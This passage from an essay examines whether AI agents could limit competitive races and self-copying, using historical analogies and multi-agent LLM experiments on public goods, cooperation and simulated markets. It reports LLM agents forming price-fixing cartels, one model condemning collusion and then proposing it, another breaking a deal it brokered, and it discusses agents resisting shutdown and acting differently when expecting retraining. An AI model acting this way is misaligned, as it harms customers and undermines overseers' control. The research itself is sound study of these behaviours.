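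It also helped that the fishers were few, used similar boats and expected to meet again the next day. At Bodrum, another Turkish port that Ostrom studied, trawlers, small boats and charter boats competed for the same waters, and no comparable system emerged.

Agents that could inspect one another might copy the principle by giving each member a reason to look where another might cheat. A coalition could assign each member certain chips at certain hours, so that an agent running illegal copies would take computing time from a neighbour, who would notice. But the Alanya rotation worked among a fairly stable number of boats. If agents could copy themselves quickly, a lottery that gave each copy an equal chance would reward whoever multiplied fastest. The agents would have to divide computing time among the original members and make each member's copies split its share. The Alanya rules also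 divided fishing places without directly limiting the catch, so they ended the fighting but would not by themselves have prevented overfishing.

### The agreement on ozone

The most successful agreement of this kind among states concerns chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the substances the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

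Unlike birth control, this was a case of collective foresight, since governments acted before most of the predicted harm had occurred. They also had several advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it developed substitutes. The substitutes cost less than industry had feared. Members restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, which discouraged countries from staying out, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch.

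The agreement was also easier to reach than one between agents in a race. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of cutting these gases would far exceed the costs to the United States even if no other country joined. A country in that position can act without a promise from anyone else, whereas settlers racing through space each lose by slowing down alone.

Cheating did occur. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, when they should have been falling. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped again. Because the gas drifted across borders, researchers could detect it without permission to inspect a factory. Detection took about six years. In that time, a population of agents that doubled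 every four weeks would double 78 times.

Like these gases, advanced chips can be made in only a few factories. A coalition of agents could use that bottleneck to limit copying, and could refuse to trade with outsiders. Finding a substitute would be harder than it was for the gases, since refrigerators work about as well with a different one. An agent that wants more power than its rivals has no harmless substitute for power.

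### How farming spread

Assadi's example of an outcome that few people would have chosen is the spread of farming, which nobody could foresee or arrange to prevent. In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza estimated that farming crossed Europe at about a kilometre a year. Ancient DNA has since shown that it spread there mainly because farmers moved and had children, and much less because hunter-gatherers took it up.

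No one could have noticed the difference in growth rates that decided the outcome. If farmers' numbers grew only a tenth of a percentage point a year faster than their neighbours', the ratio between the two groups would change by 5% over 50 years, almost threefold over a thousand years, and about 150-fold over five thousand. Each step also made sense to the people who took it, since a family that planted some extra grain was safer the next winter. By the time the disadvantages were clear, there were too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and most would have starved if they had gone back.

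Unlike Stone Age bands, AI agents could calculate the result in advance, communicate across the world and keep records of what they had agreed. But they could become trapped in the same way. If agents multiply until they need all the available hardware, any later limit on numbers will require some of them to shut down, and those agents may resist. A limit is much easier to accept before the population has grown.

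### Developers who see the race

The companies that build AI agents cannot claim that they failed to foresee the danger, because they have described it themselves. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building more capable systems. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

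That is a version of strategy-stealing. It may well be the best choice for each company individually, as hurrying was for each settler.

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies meeting in Paris signed a declaration that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It names loss of control among the risks and says that no state or company can manage them all alone. According to the text and list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers promised to:

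- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- support evaluation by qualified independent testers, where appropriate;
- build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use".

The signatories also committed themselves to sharing information about serious incidents, and to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

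The Dutch government's list contains nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Canada's list, which the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) reported, has six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. The Call remains open to new signatories.

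The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The text sets no limit on how fast or how far a developer may go, and no penalty for breaking a promise. A developer could install every shutdown mechanism and still keep racing without using any of them. The absence of Google and Chinese laboratories matters at least as much, because a signatory that slowed down would risk falling behind them.

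Some of the conditions for a stronger agreement are in place. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and their largest data centres are hard to hide. But outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is training, and a company that slows down would lose customers and investors it can't easily replace. Governments may also see military advantages in AI, which they never saw in refrigerants.

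Agents that could read one another's code might solve the verification problem, so the developers' failure to slow down is only weak evidence that agents would fail too. The more immediate obstacle is that the first capable agents will work for these companies and governments. An agent that obeys its developer cannot accept a limit on copying that the developer rejects, even if it can verify that its rivals would comply.

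## How present AI agents behave when restraint would pay

Researchers cannot yet watch AI agents negotiate over their own successors, but they can put present agents into small races and see whether they hold back. The agents in these experiments are programs that send a written description of their situation to a language model, such as Claude or GPT, and carry out the action it picks. Developers replace models so quickly that comparisons between experimental conditions are more useful than any one model's score.

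### Shared stocks and common pots

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents live off a shared resource and must decide how much to take. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it, five agents running on the same model face one of three scenarios and succeed if they draw on the resource without depleting it. In the 2024 study, only the most powerful models succeeded, and the best of them had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents made a large difference.

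One suspected cause was that the agents did not foresee what would happen if everybody took as much as they did, so researchers added a sentence stating the largest harvest the resource could sustain. If ignorance were the main problem, models that reason more before acting should do better.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that some of them did worse. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. Each round, the agents could choose between a group whose members could reward and fine one another and a group without those powers. Each agent then received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. With all seven in one group, each token contributed returned 0.23 tokens to its contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The instructions gave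 the agents no goal.

Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 people contributed in a similar experiment in 2006. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and five or fewer 69% of the time. One of its explanations was that giving nothing maximised its payoff where nobody could penalise it.

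The results are less consistent than the paper's title suggests. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, cooperated more at higher reasoning settings. It contributed 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run.

How the agents enforced contributions may matter more to a coalition. People in 2006 gave 1.66 fines for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than fines and GPT-4o gave no fines. Rewards can hold a willing group together, but agents that never punish can't deter a defector who gains more by cheating than by collecting rewards.

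### When the rules make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in single rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

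Much of this behaviour probably comes from the instructions. The agents were told to maximise their own points, and in a single round with no enforcement, defecting is the best way to do that.

Tewolde and colleagues then tested four changes to the rules. In the first, players met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the second, they changed partners but could see a record of each partner's past moves. In the third, they could sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did, and in the fourth, they could hand their decisions to a mediator. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. The middle column assumes an equal mix of the six models. For the last column, the researchers let the higher-earning models gain share over 1,000 steps, using the same kind of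 rule as Harris.

| Rule added to the game | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7% | 2% |
| repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| changing partners, short record | 32% | not calculated |
| changing partners, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
| mediator | 70% | 100% |
| contracts | 80% | almost 100% |

Selection favored whichever behavior the rules rewarded. Without enforcement, the more generous GPT-4o died out and payoffs fell. With contracts or a mediator, models that occasionally defected declined relative to models that kept to the arrangement. Bostrom's proposal to change the fitness function rather than abolish selection works on this small scale.

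However, the calculation only changes the shares of six existing players and introduces no new variants, so it could not produce the cycles of cooperation and defection that García and van Veelen found. Newcomers are easy to add. In one of the seven tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the experimenters put a randomly playing agent back into the population at every phase to keep the population from settling, though a random player is a much milder threat than a calculating defector.

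The poor results with changing partners suggest that large coalitions could struggle to cooperate, because their members would mostly be strangers. Giving the models a fuller record of a partner's past behavior lowered cooperation, although in theory it should help them distinguish a cheat from an agent that defected only to punish one. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Present agents seem able to keep a deal with a known partner but still far from able to run a reputation system.

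### Selection the agents cannot see

Larger groups without contracts or mediators fared much worse in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). Willis, Zhao and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that followed one of these strategies. Over 2,000 generations, users compared earnings and tended to copy the model and attitude of better earners.

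When the assistants played in groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. The population achieved 4% to 23% of the possible gains, compared with 57% to 91% in groups of four.

Arithmetic explains part of the gap. In one of the games, the experimenters doubled all contributions and divided the total equally among the players. A player who contributed one unit therefore got back half a unit in a group of four, but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. If half the users favour cooperation, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64.

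The players in these games were anonymous and could not communicate, so they resemble strangers sharing an overloaded computer service much more than parties to a treaty. Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations need institutions to support cooperation.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a population of only 12. The models' tendency to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma survived selection, but it was fragile when random errors changed their moves. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models tested. In the larger simulation, however, GPT-5.4 Mini assistants instructed to be selfish made up 65% of the population in one game and 80% in another. The two results are compatible because the same model can write a good cooperative strategy or a good selfish one.

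In these studies the agents had instructions about how selfish to be, or at least knew what game they were playing. The agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) had neither such instructions nor knowledge of the game. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one that received a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. No agent learned the payment rule or whether its answers were right.

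In one market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer and paid one unit for each token, or fragment of a word, that it wrote. The first agents wrote about 309 tokens per answer. At that rate, an agent would lose 209 units a round and use up its starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. By the end, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, at which an agent would last about 17 rounds. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, because these models calculate by writing out their steps. In eight runs out of ten, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. In another market, where the experimenters fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

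The market selected for brevity, and accuracy fell as a side effect, although nobody had asked for wrong answers and no agent had chosen to give them. A eudaemonic agent could lose friendship or play in the same way if those traits were correlated with something that competition selected against. The experiment therefore provides a baseline for blind selection, against which researchers could compare agents that know they are under selection.

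### Agents that know the losers will go

In at least two experiments, researchers have told agents that poor performers will not continue. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which one player gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Partners never met again, but each donor could see what the recipient had recently given to others. After 12 rounds, the half that earned more survived, a rule the instructions stated from the start. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

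That rule makes generosity dangerous, because an agent that gives away 10 units falls 30 units behind its partner in a contest that only half of the agents will survive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents nevertheless became much more generous in three runs out of five. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 40%, while one in the tenth generation opened with 62% and gave less to anyone who had recently given under 24%. GPT-4o agents became less generous, with the opening gift falling from 20% to 6% in the examples that Vallinder and Hughes print.

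Small differences at the start seemed to matter. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. These results hint at a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

Claude agents did better when they had the option to punish, though they hardly ever used it. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

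Claude's success has two possible explanations other than foresight overcoming selection. In the terms of the Price equation, average generosity can rise because generous agents survive or because new agents are more generous than the ones they learned from. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of both but could not separate them. They also gave every agent the sentence about survival, so they had no uninformed group to compare against.

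The other experiment is Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. They were told that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", according to *Andon Labs*, a set of online notes about Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of Mythos Preview behaved substantially more aggressively in the simulation than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

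Neither experiment offered the agents a way to end the contest or an arrangement under which all of them would survive.

The kind of contest also affects how often agents attack each other. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) put agents in a simulated world where some would die, and attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions even under moderate pressure. When all the agents survived and competed only for the chance to reproduce, the attacks stopped completely. Selection continued in the second world, since some agents still left more successors than others, but it no longer rewarded violence. The behaviour may owe much to the human writing about war and courtship in the models' training data. Even so, a coalition that could not stop selection might still do much good by ensuring that agents survived losing a contest.

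### Cartels as suspended races

Sellers who undercut one another are in a race to the bottom. Each gains customers by cutting its price a little, but all end up with thin profits. In a cartel, sellers agree to suspend this race. Cartels among AI sellers are the clearest case so far of AI agents restraining competition among themselves, and they do so at the expense of customers, who pay higher prices.

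Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit and could see the other's past prices, but the two could not exchange messages. The researchers ran 21 simulations of 300 periods with each of two versions of the instructions. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, though prices were lower with the version that mentioned undercutting. With the other version, which only repeated the profit goal, total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have made. In a later revision, the researchers report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

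Under the demand formula in these simulations, two competing firms with production costs of 1 per unit would charge about 1.47, and a perfect cartel would charge about 1.93. The cartel price would raise the share of potential customers who buy nothing from 6% to 27%. For every 100 potential customers, the two firms together would gain about 23 units of profit and the customers would lose about 39 units of value, so the sellers' restraint would cause a net loss of about 16 units.

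The agents kept prices high partly for fear of retaliation. They kept written notes from one period to the next. Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows modest foresight, since the agent held back because of what it expected its rival to do next.

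Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that such restraint depends on details of how a firm sets up its agent. In their harsher market, all customers bought from the cheaper seller. Agents that chose a new price every period and saw the full history of both firms' prices could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing plans every 25 periods, drifted towards competitive prices when they played each other. When the researchers paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly to take the customers, and both still charged more than their costs.

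The contrast fits the earlier results on visible preferences, where restraint spread among agents that could observe one another. It also means a regulator could break up some cartels by limiting what their agents see, without changing the models. A coalition that wanted to restrain copying would instead need to make every member's behaviour easy for the others to observe.

Agents that can message each other often propose a cartel outright. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors, without any hint from the experimenters. Andon Labs has seen the same in its vending simulation, where agents can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there. By May, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026),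 Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors.

The trend then reversed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 finished behind both models despite colluding.

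Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later proposed it in the same run, calling it market stabilisation. It also once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. It might therefore behave better in a real market, or it might only hide its misconduct better.

A refusal like GPT-5.5's protects customers. But a treaty to limit copying is also an agreement among competitors to hold back, so agents trained to reject every such agreement would reject the treaty too. To accept it while still protecting customers, agents would have to consider whom an agreement harms, which is harder to train than a flat refusal.

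It is also much easier for AI agents to make a deal than to keep it. In an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each paid $1.50 per bottle. According to Reece (2026), who draws on TechCrunch's account, Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. If three sellers split the market equally at $2.15, each makes about 22 cents for every customer in the market. A seller that wins every customer at $2.14 makes 64 cents, so cutting the price by one cent almost triples its profit until the others respond.

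According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Sol won that round with about $7,400, while Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. If someone had copied the winner into a new round, the new agents would have descended from the one that proposed the price floor and then undercut it. One round with three agents cannot show that cheating caused the win, since Sol may have won by running its business better. But Sol behaved much as Goedecke would expect of an agent that gains more by breaking a deal than by keeping it.

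### Agents that commit in public

Agents could not break this kind of promise if each had to hand over its pricing program first and could not change it. The theory of program equilibrium predicts cooperation in that case, and a few experiments have begun to test whether language models can use the opportunity. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, agents wrote programs, exchanged the code and then let the programs play. Some of the programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted their moves to it, rather than only checking whether it was an exact copy of their own.

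The assistants that Willis and colleagues studied were also programs written by language models, and a developer could have read them all before use. But the programs had no access to one another's code. Each received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. Publishing a program does little to support cooperation if the other players cannot base their choices on its code.

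The mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested come closer to a working treaty. Each agent proposed a mediator that could make decisions for the players, and the agents voted on the proposals. They could see the winning mediator's full plan before choosing whether to delegate to it. A plan might be, for example, to cooperate if both players delegated and to defect if only one did. Against an equal mix of players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than 85% of the full cooperative payoff, and GPT-5.2 earned 76%.

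GPT-4o earned only 24%. In some cases it identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. The model that cooperated most readily without enforcement was therefore the worst at using enforcement when it was available. Its successors cooperated less readily without enforcement but were much better at identifying an arrangement that made trust unnecessary. If that pattern continues, agents may depend more on institutions and less on goodwill as they become more capable.

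The experimenters guaranteed that the mediator would run exactly as written. Outside the laboratory, the parties would have to verify this themselves. The results therefore show how willing and able the agents were to use a binding commitment, but not how agents could make one.

### Borrowed aims and short horizons

Nearly all the agents' aims came from a few lines of text. Tewolde and colleagues told their players to maximise points, Willis and colleagues told some of theirs to be selfish, and changing a few phrases in the pricing experiments moved prices substantially. An agent that defects may therefore be following instructions rather than being greedy. Some models also act differently when they expect their developers to retrain them, so present systems can sometimes respond to the prospect of having their aims changed.

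*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents could reproduce the overall level of cooperation in a human experiment without following the rules that individual people had followed. Two populations that cooperate at the same rate might therefore respond very differently to a defector or a change in the stakes.

The experiments are also too short to reveal slow selection. Each run by Vallinder and Hughes lasted ten generations, which would barely change the share of a rare trait with a 5% advantage. In most of the other studies, the agents did not reproduce. The vending agents simply finished with different amounts of money, and Tewolde and colleagues calculated afterwards how the models' shares would have changed.

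The largest gap in these experiments is that the agents aim only for points, so they have no reason to resist selection that favours points. More runs of the same kind would not fill that gap. A closer test would give agents something to spend resources on besides growth, tell them that the fastest growers will be copied, and let them negotiate before play begins. One group could have the power to enforce a limit on copying, while another could only make promises. Comparing them with a third group that isn't told the selection rule would show how much of any difference came from foresight.
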